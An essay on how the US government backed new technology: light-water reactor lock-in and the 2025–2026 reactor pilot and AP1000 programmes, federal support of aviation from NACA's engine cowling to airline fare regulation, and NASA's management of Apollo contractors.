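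The argument assumes that costs fall with experience. Suppose the unit cost of a design falls by 10% each time the number built doubles. The first unit of design A costs 100, and the first unit of design B would cost 85. If the Navy has already paid for seven units of A, the eighth costs about 73. A utility choosing between that and the first unit of B will buy A, and so will the next utility. Yet the eighth unit of B would have cost only 62. No single buyer has a reason to pay for the early units that would bring down the cost of B.

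Gillespie and colleagues argue instead that the Commission tried a wide range of designs, and that light water proved the most economical and reliable in both the experiments and the demonstration plants. When General Electric made its first turnkey offer in 1963, the plants based on other designs were unfinished, in technical trouble or already abandoned. The Commission gave up on the organic-cooled design that year and dropped the sodium-graphite design in 1964, after Hallam's equipment failed. The Fermi breeder started up in 1963, and its core partially melted in 1966. Heavy-water projects also fell behind. The gas-cooled reactor at Peach Bottom was completed in 1967, after utilities had already ordered dozens of light-water plants.

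These results count against the idea that light water won only because it came first. They are weaker evidence of which design was best, because most of the alternatives had one demonstration plant each, and one failure is not enough to tell a bad design from a bad first attempt. Pathfinder, a boiling-water reactor with added equipment to heat the steam further, never entered commercial operation either, but other boiling-water plants showed that the basic idea worked. The contest was also uneven from the start, since the pressurised-water reactor was by far the largest project in the Commission's five-year programme of 1954 and drew on Rickover's naval work.

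Later events fit Cowan's account better. In 1964 the Commission asked industry to propose other reactors that would use fuel more efficiently. It received four proposals and accepted two, but only one plant was built, at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado. Within four years the programme had disappeared, under pressure from small budgets, the breeder reactor and commercial light-water plants. The Commission worried that such designs faced "a severe test" against light-water reactors.

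But the rising costs are a problem for Cowan's argument. If American light-water reactors became more expensive as utilities built more of them, experience cannot have given them a growing cost advantage, at least not in the United States. Their lead must have come from something else, probably the backing of two large manufacturers and the confidence that the turnkey plants created. Utilities settled on light water before they knew what it cost. This was still a kind of lock-in, but it depended more on expectations than on savings from experience. Nobody knows whether another design would have been cheaper, because no American manufacturer built one in large numbers.

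### Federal support in 2025 and 2026

After 2000 the Energy Department helped pay for new light-water designs and guaranteed $8.3 billion in loans for two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia. Both are AP1000s, a Westinghouse pressurised-water model, and are now operating. Since 2025 the federal government has pursued two larger efforts, one for new types of small reactor and one for more AP1000s.

The first is the Reactor Pilot Program, which began with an executive order President Trump signed in May 2025. The order set a goal of at least three test reactors reaching criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the Energy Department selected 11 projects. It authorises the test reactors itself, through a process that copies many steps of ordinary commercial licensing, as World Nuclear News reported in *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

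The programme beat its goal. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 reached criticality in early June, and reactors by Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics followed by the morning of 4 July. *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (Patel, 2026) reports that Oklo's Groves reactor in Texas, whose criticality was announced in early August, was the fifth and the first on private land. Oklo said it had made or bought every component itself, including the fuel. The total was still five in November, when the president of the American Nuclear Society celebrated it in POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

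These results came quickly, but criticality is an early step. The tests by Antares, Valar and Aalo were all zero-power demonstrations, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Celebrates First Advanced Reactor Criticality*, *Department of Energy Celebrates Second Advanced Reactor Achieving Criticality* (2026) and *Department of Energy Celebrates Fourth Criticality Ahead of July 4th Goal* (2026), respectively. A reactor at zero power produces almost no heat, so such a test can confirm that the physicists calculated the core correctly but reveals little about cooling, wear or the cost of electricity. Hallam and Fermi also started up before their troubles began. Groves is a low-power reactor meant to prepare for making medical and industrial isotopes, so it will not show what electricity would cost either.

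Some firms are moving towards generating electricity. Antares has signed a fuel agreement with the manufacturer BWX Technologies, and the Energy Department is reviewing Antares's Mark-1 reactor, which would generate power (Patel, *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*, 2026). Commercial plants will still need a licence from the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). On 22 October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants use test data from federal demonstration reactors (Patel, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*, 2026). A pilot reactor may therefore help its developer get a licence sooner, even if it never sells power.

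The pilot programme is a looser response to the Shippingport dilemma than the demonstration rounds were. The department selects projects and judges their safety, while several firms pursue their own designs at the same time. By contrast, in its partnership with Westinghouse, the government has picked one established company and one reactor.

In 2025 the Commerce Department agreed with Westinghouse's owners, Cameco and Brookfield, to promote at least $80 billion of new reactors using Westinghouse technology. *US nuclear giant Westinghouse files for IPO* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the arrangement includes an equity stake for the government. In July 2026 Westinghouse submitted a confidential draft filing for a public sale of shares. The sale had not yet taken place in late October, when the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Westinghouse is adding more fuel to a nuclear revival ahead of IPO* (2026)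 reported the company's plan for a $1 billion fuel factory in South Carolina.

Funding for the reactors is less certain than the announcements suggest. In June 2026 the Energy Department conditionally offered $17.5 billion in loans for parts that take years to make, such as pressure vessels, for up to ten AP1000s. World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026) describes up to five projects of two reactors each, owned jointly by Westinghouse and a utility or energy company. Both partners would have to commit $500 million each to a project before it could draw on its loan. If all five went ahead, the private owners would put in $5 billion against the state's $17.5 billion. Westinghouse would supply the parts at a fixed price, reviving the turnkey contract for components only. The EIA's analysis of the earlier reactors found that cost increases were most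 closely related to construction time, so whoever pays for the building work would still bear much of the risk of delays.

On 1 October, the Commerce Department outlined a $120 billion framework with South Korea for six AP1000s and two Korean reactors in the United States. *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Korean companies might also buy a large minority stake in Westinghouse. The framework is non-binding, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Korean government is negotiating to fund Westinghouse nuclear plants* (2026), and it names no sites, although Cameco expects the reactors to stand on federal land. Construction accounts for $100 billion, and the other $20 billion is a reserve for overruns. A 20% reserve would have covered only a small part of the cost increases of the 1970s. However, two AP1000s are already finished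 at Vogtle, whereas buyers in the 1960s had no finished plant of the size they were ordering. The governments have yet to settle the commercial terms of each project, including who pays if the reserve runs out.

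## How did governments support aviation without running it as one project?

Between 1915 and 1978 the US government supported civil aviation mainly by running research laboratories, paying airlines to carry mail, buying military aircraft and limiting competition between airlines. Private firms decided which airliners to build, then designed and sold them. The main exceptions were the supersonic airliners and the European manufacturer Airbus, both of which governments backed directly.

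These supports began at different times and for different reasons, but they reinforced one another. Mowery (2015) builds on earlier work with the economist Nathan Rosenberg in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, and argues that federal policy was unusual because it affected both supply and demand. Research money increased the supply of new technology, while mail contracts and regulation gave airlines reasons to buy it.

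### A laboratory for the whole industry

Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in 1915 to study the problems of flight "with a view to their practical solution". Its budgets from 1915 to 1940 totalled $81 million in 1972 dollars, less than a third of what its successor, NASA, spent on aeronautics in a single year in the late 1970s. Before the Second World War, NACA mostly did testing for manufacturers and the armed services at its Langley laboratory in Virginia.

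Its main tools were wind tunnels, which blow air past a model or a stationary aircraft so that engineers can measure the forces on it. The Propeller Research Tunnel, in service from 1927, was 20 feet across and could hold a full-size engine and fuselage. A public tunnel like this spared several competing manufacturers the cost of building their own.

The best-known result from this tunnel was a metal engine cover, or cowling. Many aircraft of the 1920s had radial engines, whose cylinders stuck out in a ring. The wind cooled the cylinders, but they caused a lot of drag. At NACA's first conference for manufacturers, in May 1926, someone asked how far a cowling could extend over the cylinders before the engine overheated. Hansen, in *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, could not establish who asked, but considers Captain Holden Richardson, a Navy aircraft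 designer, a likely candidate.

Fred Weick, the engineer who ran the tunnel, had no complete theory of how cowlings worked. He designed ten arrangements, from an uncovered engine to a fully enclosed one, and his team measured the cooling and drag of each. The fully enclosed engine overheated at first. The engineers added baffles to guide air over its hottest parts and changed the air inlets and outlets until it ran about as cool as an uncovered one. The resulting cowling, No. 10, reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional cowling.

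The team then fitted No. 10 to a Curtiss Hawk borrowed from the Army, and its top speed rose from 118 to 137 miles per hour. The power needed to overcome drag increases with the cube of speed. If the propeller delivered the same power in both tests, the drag coefficient of the whole aircraft must have fallen to

(118 / 137)³ ≈ 0.64

of its earlier value, a reduction of about 36%.

NACA chose not to patent the cowling, so any firm could use it, and manufacturers around the world adopted it in the 1930s. The agency told the press that a cowling would cost about $25 per aircraft and might save the industry more than $5 million a year, which was more than Congress had given NACA in its entire history. The estimate was promotional, as NACA wanted a bigger wind tunnel, which Congress approved in 1929. Hansen thinks NACA took too much credit. Cruder cowlings already existed, every type of aircraft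 needed its own version, and the aircraft in the flight tests happened to suit the design. Even so, the cowling gave a large gain in speed for little money.

Industry influenced NACA's research without controlling it. According to *Model Research*, the agency's official history (Roland, 1985), NACA accepted every request from the armed services that did not duplicate other work, but a technical subcommittee first had to approve proposals from manufacturers. In 1927 Edward Warner, an assistant secretary of the Navy, suggested adding three or four industry representatives to the main technical committees. George Lewis, NACA's director of research, objected that the committees would become unwieldy and that nobody could divide the seats fairly among the firms. Manufacturers had only places on the subcommittees and an annual conference at Langley.

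The conferences favoured large companies, which could more easily afford to send people and so heard results months before publication. These companies also used the conferences to ask for help with the next aircraft they had to sell, which pulled NACA away from long-range research.

### Why NACA missed the jet engine

American engineers fell behind on the jet engine, and critics have blamed NACA. Frank Whittle in Britain and two German teams were developing jets in the 1930s, but NACA did not appoint a special committee on the subject until 1941, after intelligence reports about the German work reached Washington.

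The basic ideas behind jet aircraft were public. Whittle's patent was published in 1932, and a German researcher presented the swept wing, which makes very fast flight more efficient, at a conference in Rome in 1935. An engineer at the US National Bureau of Standards had studied jet propulsion in the 1920s. He concluded in 1924 that it was feasible but would cost too much to run at about 250 miles per hour, the speed he expected aircraft to reach. His conclusion was correct for that speed, since jet transports have a real advantage only above about 450 miles per hour. Recognising the value of a jet engine required imagining a different aircraft around it, which took theoretical aerodynamics, a field in which the United States was weak.

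NACA's way of choosing projects made this harder. In its 1930 annual report, NACA stated that the main theory was settled and that it saw no outstanding new general problems. Roland writes that the Langley engineers, absorbed in their wind tunnels, "lost sight of events outside those narrow chambers". Their clients wanted better versions of the aircraft they already had. According to a historian quoted by Mowery, manufacturers waited for the Army to state its needs, the Army relied on NACA for fundamental research, and NACA left new kinds of engine to the Army and the manufacturers.

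The charge against NACA is therefore fair, but the armed services share the blame because they also failed to fund basic research. Not all other governments did better. In Britain, Whittle worked for nearly a decade without substantial state support, and one of the German pioneers, Hans von Ohain, worked for a private company, Heinkel. In the United States, the mining heir Harry Guggenheim did more than the government to build up aerodynamic theory, by paying for laboratories at seven universities.

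The United States caught up in jet engines by spending military money outside NACA. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army's air forces, saw a British jet fly in May 1941, obtained the plans and hired General Electric to build an engine from them. Britain, then in serious danger, charged no royalties.

### Paying airlines to carry mail

Shared research was of little use to firms with no customers. In the mid-1920s American airlines sold only a few hundred passenger tickets a year, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, so their first steady civilian customer was the Post Office. It had been flying the mail itself, but the Kelly Act of 1925 let it hire private companies, and it began awarding routes that October. Several of today's large airlines, including United and American, descend from these contractors, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge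 (1923-1929)*. Investment in the aircraft industry rose from $15 million in 1926 to more than $250 million in 1929. The mail was only one cause of this boom, which also owed a lot to general prosperity and Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic.

The early airmail contracts paid by weight, and the rates came to exceed the cost of carrying the mail. Airlines could therefore make money by flying more mail of any kind. Some sent bulk packages and large amounts of junk mail, according to *Airmail Comes of Age*, a history by the Federal Aviation Administration. Many carriers were small and flew old aircraft on short routes.

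Walter Folger Brown, the postmaster general under President Hoover, wanted fewer and stronger airlines that would also carry passengers. Under the McNary–Watres Act of 1930, the Post Office paid for the space that an airline made available, whether or not mail filled it. If an aircraft had room for 1,000 pounds of mail but carried only 300, the old system paid the airline for 300 pounds and the new one paid it for the whole space. An airline with a larger aircraft received more from the Post Office and could sell any remaining room to passengers. The Post Office also paid extra for multiple engines, radio and navigation equipment. These payments made a modern airliner more profitable than an old mail plane, although the government did not choose an aircraft or pay anyone to design one.

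The new system ended the reward for padding the mail, but the government now paid for empty space. It also gave one official, Brown, great power over the industry. The San Diego Air & Space Museum's *The Airmail Scandal* describes how he used it to direct most of the airmail to three companies, the future United, TWA and American, at a meeting that critics called the "Spoils Conference". Many smaller airlines went out of business.

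A Senate inquiry later exposed how Brown had awarded the contracts. In February 1934 President Roosevelt cancelled them and ordered the Army to fly the mail. After nine years of contracting, the government no longer had people trained for the job. Army pilots had little practice in flying at night or by instruments, the winter weather was bad, and about a dozen airmen died in crashes. Private airlines had the routes back within months.

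The Air Mail Act of 1934 required the Post Office to accept the lowest bid and forced aircraft manufacturers to give up their airlines. United Aircraft, for example, had combined Boeing, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and an airline. A manufacturer that owned an airline could favour it when new aircraft were scarce. After the separation, each manufacturer had to win customers on the merits of its aircraft.

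By then the airliners that Brown had wanted were arriving. Boeing's 247 came first, and the Douglas DC-3 followed in 1936. The DC-3 cost about $3 million to develop and nearly 50% less to operate than the Ford Trimotor, an airliner ten years older. Douglas used NACA's research on cowlings, wing sections, engine position and retractable landing gear. It also used a new aluminium alloy from the private company Alcoa, and better fuels. From 1936 to 1941, 86% of the airliners delivered to the main domestic airlines were DC-3s.

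### Wartime factories

In May 1940 Roosevelt called for an industry that could make 50,000 aircraft a year. At the time it was making little more than 2,000. No manufacturer would build factories on that scale for orders that might end with the war, so the government set up the Defense Plant Corporation, which built and equipped factories, kept ownership and leased them to companies such as Douglas and Bell. By 1945 the corporation had spent more than $9 billion on 2,300 projects in many industries, according to PBS's *Brother, Can You Spare A Billion?*. John Snyder, one of its executives, recalled building 15 or 20 aircraft plants, as quoted in American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*.

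The aircraft companies rented their plants, sold aircraft to the armed services and meant to stay in business, whereas DuPont had run the government's plant at Hanford for a fee and then left. Over the Second World War and the Korean War, private firms supplied only 22% of the aircraft industry's new plant and equipment, according to *The Jetmakers*, a history of the industry. The government also financed work in progress through "progress payments", at a rate of 90%, so firms needed much less capital of their own.

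Orders collapsed after 1945, as they had after the First World War, when American output fell from 14,000 aircraft in 1918 to 263 military ones in 1922. This time, a presidential commission under Thomas Finletter recommended emergency military spending in 1948 to keep manufacturers in business, as *Survival in the Air Age* explains, and Congress readily agreed. The commission wanted enough orders to keep the industry ready for another war. Some military orders were therefore industrial policy, although their purpose was defence.

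### Who paid for the Boeing 707?

The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, drew on both public and private money. In the late 1940s Boeing won Air Force contracts for two large jet bombers, the B-47 and the B-52. Boeing's chief aerodynamics engineer had reached a German research institute on the day Germany surrendered, and the swept-wing data he found there changed the design of the B-47. Through its work on the bombers, Boeing learned how to build big, fast aircraft with several jet engines.

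Boeing then spent $16 million of its own money on a prototype that could lead to both a tanker and an airliner, according to its *KC-135 marks 70 years in flight* (2026). The Dash 80, as the prototype was known, was a small engineering risk because it followed from the bombers, but a huge financial one, according to Air & Space's *Dash 80*. For comparison, Boeing's entire profit in 1956 was $32 million.

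The Dash 80 first flew in July 1954. The Air Force needed a tanker fast enough to refuel its jet bombers, and it did not want two different tanker fleets, which would have complicated supply and crew training. It chose Boeing's design, the KC-135, which first flew in August 1956, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Celebrating 70 Years of the KC-135*.

| Part of the work | Who paid |
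|---|---|
| First American jet engine, from a British design | US military |
| Early swept-wing research | German state and industry |
| B-47 and B-52 bombers | US Air Force |
| Dash 80 prototype | Boeing, $16 million |
| KC-135 tanker | US Air Force |
| 707 airliner | Boeing, which had written off $165 million by the end of 1960 |

It is uncertain how much the KC-135 tanker helped the 707 airliner. Douglas built a similar jet, the DC-8, without a tanker order, and had written off $298 million by the end of 1960, $133 million more than Boeing. Mowery concludes that the KC-135 bore a major share of the 707's development costs. But Miller and Sawers, the historians who supplied the write-off figures, wrote only that the tanker "may have" covered some of those costs and that it provided a few of the tools. The write-offs also include production losses, so part of the gap may reflect how well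 each firm built and sold its aircraft.

Public contracts helped Boeing to afford the prototype it built with its "own money". Its sales of $1 billion in 1956 were almost wholly military, according to Fortune's *The Selling of the 707* (1957). Profit was only 3.2% of sales but 21.6% of the capital invested in the company, largely because Boeing leased so many of its facilities from the government. Military contracts also let firms recover some of their research spending as overhead. Boeing still took a risk, since it built the prototype before it had an order for either aircraft.

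Jet airliners were risky to develop. Britain's de Havilland put the first one, the Comet, into service in 1952. The company's experience with military jets came from a small single-engine fighter. Repeated changes in cabin pressure weakened the Comet's fuselage, several aircraft crashed, and the type left service in 1954. De Havilland did not return to the market until 1958, when the larger Boeing 707 also arrived.

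### Controlled fares and the race for new aircraft

From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. It used these powers to keep new companies out of the main long-distance routes and to prevent price competition. This economic control was separate from the safety certification of aircraft, which continued after 1978.

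Airlines that could not offer cheaper tickets competed on service, and the newest aircraft was one of the best things they could advertise. The large airlines each wanted to be the first to fly a new model, so they ordered early and paid manufacturers partly in advance. Those payments covered some of the development costs, so passengers in effect helped to finance new airliners through their fares.

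The Board did not control airlines that flew only within California, so they can be compared with the regulated ones. The economist William Jordan found that the airlines in his study flew more than 40 aircraft types between 1946 and 1965, and that the large regulated airlines introduced all but two of them. The California carriers competed on price and were slower to adopt jets and pressurised cabins. They also flew shorter routes, where speed matters less, so regulation may not explain the whole difference.

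Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, argued that regulation let airlines charge domestic fares as much as 50% to 100% higher than they would otherwise have been. The GAO estimated that passengers paid an extra $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. Airlines spent most of this money on competing with one another, through frequent flights, empty seats and new aircraft, rather than keeping it as profit. Regulation also favoured long routes, and American manufacturers neglected small airliners, leaving that market largely to firms such as Fokker in the Netherlands.

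Mowery, in *Federal Funding of Research and Development in Transportation*, examined whether the faster adoption of new aircraft was worth the price. The calculation compared public and private spending on civil aircraft research with the later savings in airline operating costs. If research took seven years to reach the fleet, the return was more than 24% a year. Adding the full cost of regulation to the cost of research made the return negative, while adding only a quarter of the regulatory cost reduced it to a little over 6%.

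These figures probably make regulation look worse than it was. They measure savings against the fleet of 1965, when jets were already common, so they exclude the switch to jets, when the race to buy new aircraft may have mattered most. They also exclude safety. Even so, high fares were an expensive way to encourage innovation, and the cost never appeared in a government budget. Congress ended the controls with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978.

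### Did military demand do most of the work?

Spending figures for aircraft after the Second World War support Ruttan's view that military buying was important. From 1945 to 1982 the aircraft industry's research and development cost nearly $104 billion in 1972 dollars. The Defense Department paid $77 billion of this, almost three quarters, and the industry paid about $17 billion. Most of the military money went into weapons, so the military's share of spending overstates its contribution to the success of airliners. But military funding also produced some of the most important civilian advances. The Air Force paid for the first high-bypass engine, which was for a giant military transport, the C-5A. High-bypass engines send most of their air around the core and use less fuel, and they made the Boeing 747 and other wide-body airliners possible.

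Military demand mattered less before 1940. The armed services had helped develop better engines, but mail contracts gave airlines a reason to buy modern aircraft, and NACA's research went into the DC-3 when military orders were small. Manufacturers also shared most of their airframe patents through a pool formed in 1917 under government pressure.

After the war, military programmes helped airliners more when the Air Force needed bombers, tankers or transports, which resembled airliners, than when it needed fighters. By the 1980s the benefit partly ran the other way, and the Air Force was buying the KC-10, a tanker that McDonnell Douglas had developed from its DC-10 airliner. Douglas had also brought out the DC-8, a rival to Boeing's 707, without a tanker programme, which is further evidence against giving Boeing's tanker too much credit. Military programmes had made jet engines practical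 for both Boeing and Douglas, but each still had to design an airliner, find customers and survive heavy losses.

Mowery's emphasis on the combination of supports therefore fits the whole period better than an explanation based on military demand alone. It also fits what happened when the supports weakened. Military work became less useful to airliner manufacturers from the late 1960s, and airlines were less willing to pay in advance after deregulation in 1978, so manufacturers carried more of the risk themselves. Lockheed stopped making airliners, and McDonnell Douglas became cautious about new designs. Mowery thought these decisions were closely related to deregulation but could not point to an explicit link. The two companies had also hurt each other by building similar wide-body aircraft for the same market.

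## How did NASA build Apollo through contractors?

NASA decided what Apollo needed, chose the firms and checked their work. The firms did most of the detailed design and nearly all the building. During the 1960s, NASA spent 80% to 90% of its budget on contracts, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. NASA's staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 by 1966, while contractor employment grew faster, from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. Levine's *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (1982) puts the peak combined workforce at 420,000 in early 1966.

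NASA's policy of relying on industry predated Apollo. President Eisenhower's administration distrusted large government establishments, and the agency's first head, Keith Glennan, used contractors from the start. James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, kept the policy because aerospace companies already had the people and because contracts won political support. California, New York and Louisiana received 60% of the money for research and development contracts, but firms passed on 40% to 50% of the value of major contracts to subcontractors, often in other states.

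More than 500 contractors worked on Apollo, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*. These firms had the largest parts of the Saturn V rocket and the spacecraft:

| Part | Builder |
|---|---|
| Saturn V first stage | Boeing, after NASA had built the first two itself |
| Saturn V second stage, the S-II | North American Aviation |
| Saturn V third stage | Douglas |
| Engines for all three stages | Rocketdyne, a division of North American |
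| Saturn V instruments | IBM |
| Command and service modules, which took the crew to lunar orbit and back | North American Aviation |
| Lunar module, which landed | Grumman |
| Automatic equipment for testing the spacecraft | General Electric |

North American held a large share of the work, partly because NASA wanted more competition. Douglas already had a contract for a stage that burned liquid hydrogen, and NASA gave the S-II to North American so that another company would learn to use the fuel.

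### Engineers who could check the work

In 1962 a panel under the federal budget director, David Bell, set out which tasks the government should never contract out. Officials had to decide what work to do, who would do it, when and at what cost. To do this well they needed to understand the hardware, so NASA kept some research and construction in its own centres. Wernher von Braun, whose team at the Marshall centre in Alabama developed the Saturn rockets, argued that good engineers would not stay unless they could keep in touch with "the hardware and its problems".

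In the 1950s the Air Force, which lacked engineers of its own, had hired a private company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to direct the other contractors on its long-range missiles. NASA had more expertise, but its headquarters could not recruit enough people to plan how Apollo's parts would fit together, so it asked the telephone company AT&T to set up a firm for the purpose, Bellcomm. NASA also hired General Electric to help check the reliability of other companies' hardware. One General Electric official recalled that the staff of the spacecraft centre in Houston thought of his colleagues as "Headquarters spies".

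Between 1962 and May 1968, the number of contract workers providing various services to NASA rose from 3,525 to 31,511, while the number of civil servants rose from 23,511 to 33,202. Levine concludes that NASA had no other way to meet its schedule and never gave up control. But Robert Gilruth, the director in Houston, told headquarters in 1968 that his centre had been very weak in systems engineering and probably too dependent on contractors to run mission control.

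### Managers from the missile programme

NASA had good engineers but little experience of managing anything as large as Apollo. Landis reports in *50 Years After the Eagle Landed* that the contract for Mercury, NASA's first crewed capsule, had grown from $19 million to $143 million. In September 1964 Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager, warned that on current trends Apollo would miss its deadline. A study that autumn found that the average NASA project was taking about twice as long as planned.

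George Mueller, who took over human spaceflight at NASA in 1963, came from a company that had helped direct the Air Force's Minuteman missile programme. He asked the Air Force for Samuel Phillips, the general who had run Minuteman, and Phillips became director of Apollo. Phillips then asked for Air Force officers to fill 55 more posts, mostly in project control.

They brought what Johnson, in *The Secret of Apollo*, calls systems management, a way of organising people to produce something new and dependable quickly and at a predictable cost. The Air Force had developed it because missiles often failed where one part met another. For example, a rocket's vibration could break an electrical connection that had worked in bench tests, and neither the engine builder nor the electrical engineer could solve the problem alone.

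Phillips's main tool was configuration management, in which engineers agree on a written specification for every part. Anyone who wants to change a part must state how the change will affect the design, the cost and the schedule, and managers approve or reject it before work begins. If a company wants a heavier battery in the spacecraft, for example, the rocket must lift more, and the builders of other parts may have to save weight. Without a formal procedure, those builders might learn of the change only when the parts arrive in Florida.

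Many NASA engineers resisted these controls, but Johnson credits Mueller and Phillips with reforming the programme, in a passage reproduced in NASA's *ASK Bookshelf* (2013). Mueller made the centres strengthen project management, test more on the ground and report more fully, while Phillips introduced regular reviews of each project.

### From fixed fees to incentives

In 1961 most of NASA's development contracts were cost-plus with a fixed fee. Johnson notes that such contracts forced the government to employ many people to monitor the companies. NASA began adding incentives for cost, delivery dates and technical performance. It issued one incentive contract in fiscal year 1961 and 34 in 1964, and by mid-1966 it was managing about 200.

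For Apollo, Mueller's office ranked schedule first, cost second and performance third. Mueller believed that the only way to hold down costs was to stay on schedule, because a delay means paying the whole workforce for longer.

In 1966 the consultants Booz, Allen and Hamilton studied 15 of the contracts, worth $1.5 billion. They found that incentives improved delivery and performance when NASA applied them properly. But the size of the reward had little to do with how hard a company tried, since firms also wanted the next contract and feared public failure. Incentives could not stop costs from growing when the design kept changing. Because incentives also made the work riskier for companies, they asked for higher fees, perhaps 8% instead of 7%.

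Some of the rewards brought NASA little benefit. GAO examined $26.2 million in incentives for early delivery of the Saturn V's first and third stages. The second stage was already at least five months late, so the other two would have had to wait for it anyway. NASA replied that early delivery reduced costs and allowed the programme to adjust its missions. But in October 1969 NASA and the Defense Department issued new guidance that generally favoured penalties for lateness over rewards for finishing early.

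North American's S-II, the second stage that ran late, stayed on a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract throughout. NASA had planned to convert the contract, but the stage had too many problems.

### North American and the Phillips review

In November 1965 Phillips took a team to North American's space division in California to find out why the S-II and the command and service modules were late and over budget. NASA's *Phillips Report* (1965) contains the team's findings and the letters that Phillips and Mueller sent to the company's president, Lee Atwood, on 19 December.

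North American's estimate for ten S-II stages had more than tripled, even though NASA had reduced the amount of hardware. Important tests had slipped by more than a year. One test stage had left the factory with about 21,000 hours of work still to do, and the figure had since risen above 50,000. Mueller wrote that the company had spent four and a half years and more than half a billion dollars without firing a stage with its flight systems operating. NASA had also already dropped seven spacecraft test and flight vehicles to save time and money.

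Phillips blamed the company's management. Each department set its own schedule and budget, and managers changed the plans to match whatever had happened. The two programme managers each controlled less than half of the labour on their programmes. The team thought the division would do better with fewer people, which fits Williamson's account of cost-plus contractors hoarding staff. NASA's inspectors were also finding many defects that the company's inspectors had missed. This supports the case for keeping engineers inside the agency, although by then the company had already done the faulty work.

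NASA had few ways to force an improvement. Phillips told Atwood that the company was responsible for solving its internal problems. NASA would convert the spacecraft contract to incentives as planned, make any later incentive contract depend on performance, and send the same team back in March 1966. It would not offer incentives on the S-II, the worst-performing project, until the work was under control, because a target cost would mean little before then. This left the S-II under the contract that put the least financial pressure on its builder.

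The threat of taking the work away was weak because each side depended on the other. The two programmes made up 98% of the division's business, and a new company would have struggled to finish either one before 1970. NASA considered a second supplier for the propulsion system, and Mueller regretted not pressing harder to move the S-II to another North American division. Landis reports that Phillips's reviews led to management changes and substantial improvements at the company.

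### The fire of January 1967

On 27 January 1967 a fire broke out in the Apollo 1 capsule during a routine ground test, and the astronauts Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee died before anyone could reach them. According to Landis, NASA's investigators identified three causes: faulty wiring, a failure to appreciate the danger of a pure oxygen atmosphere, and a capsule that the crew could not leave quickly.

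Senator Walter Mondale obtained a leaked copy of Phillips's findings and used it to criticise NASA at the hearings. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center describes the findings as having little direct bearing on the disaster, although they looked like a warning that NASA had ignored. The main findings included poor workmanship but not the capsule's oxygen atmosphere or its hatch. NASA also shared responsibility for the capsule, since it set the requirements and supervised the work.

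The leak further damaged NASA's standing with Congress. The agency had not told the committees how serious its problems with North American were, and Webb had apparently not known that the review existed. He also refused to give Congress key documents about the original award because he thought disclosure would harm relations with contractors.

North American kept both contracts. The main change was that NASA hired Boeing to make sure the rocket and spacecraft would work together, a job it had intended to give North American before the fire. Boeing's work had cost $52 million by mid-1968. Its engineers could advise but not give orders. They searched the spacecraft for unintended electrical paths, an analysis that Gilruth's staff had long wanted but had lacked the people to do.

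This gave NASA a second opinion, though not a fully independent one, because Boeing built the Saturn V's first stage and already had a contract to fit the three stages together. Members of a House committee questioned whether NASA was paying Boeing twice.

### What the deadline made possible

In 1961 President Kennedy committed the country to landing astronauts on the Moon before the end of the decade. The deadline helped thousands of people settle disputes, because they could rule out any option that would miss it. It also helped managers accept risk. When Grumman's lunar module fell behind in 1968, George Low, who managed the spacecraft, suggested sending Apollo 8 around the Moon without it instead of waiting to test the module in Earth orbit. Phillips and Webb's deputy persuaded a reluctant Webb to agree.

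NASA's planetary missions are a rough comparison, since they must leave when the planets are in the right positions. By the end of 1964 they had almost no delay on average, while crewed spacecraft projects were taking more than twice the planned time. But two of the three planetary missions launched by then had failed, so a fixed date can keep a project on time but doesn't ensure that it works.

Apollo was also well funded. NASA first estimated its cost at about $20 billion, a figure Webb had raised to leave room for budget cuts. Johnson puts the cost up to the first landing at more than $19 billion. Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, puts the cost of the whole programme at $25.8 billion.

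The same focus left NASA with little to do after Apollo. Budget pressure, some of it from Apollo, ended or delayed a Mars mission, a solar observatory and a large solid-fuel rocket motor. Levine judged NASA's long-range planning inadequate. In a foreword to Levine's book, Webb answered that NASA's supporters had warned against committing to another large programme, because it would lose the votes needed to finish Apollo. This defence is plausible, since NASA's funding had peaked in 1965, four years before the landing.

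The teams broke up quickly. The workforce fell from 420,000 in early 1966 to 218,000 in 1969, the year of the first landing. Grumman virtually withdrew from spacecraft after finishing the lunar module, McDonnell merged with Douglas, and Bellcomm closed in 1972. NASA had ordered 15 Saturn Vs, and no production line followed.

The remaining suppliers became harder to replace. NASA skipped its formal comparison of bidders for only one of 11 contracts worth $5 million or more up to early 1961, but for ten of 31 between April 1964 and the end of 1965. Skipping it could be sensible in individual cases, such as one series of Delta rockets for which a new supplier would have added $10 million to $20 million and at least 18 months. But every such award gave the existing supplier more experience and made the next competition harder to hold.

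### The Space Shuttle

NASA's next large vehicle was the Space Shuttle, a partly reusable spacecraft that President Nixon approved in 1972. North American, by then merged into Rockwell, built the orbiter, and its Rocketdyne division built the main engines, again on cost-plus terms. NASA justified the Shuttle as economical, forecasting about 50 flights a year at roughly $10 million each. It flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and never more than nine times in a year. Averaged over the whole programme, each flight cost well over $1 billion.

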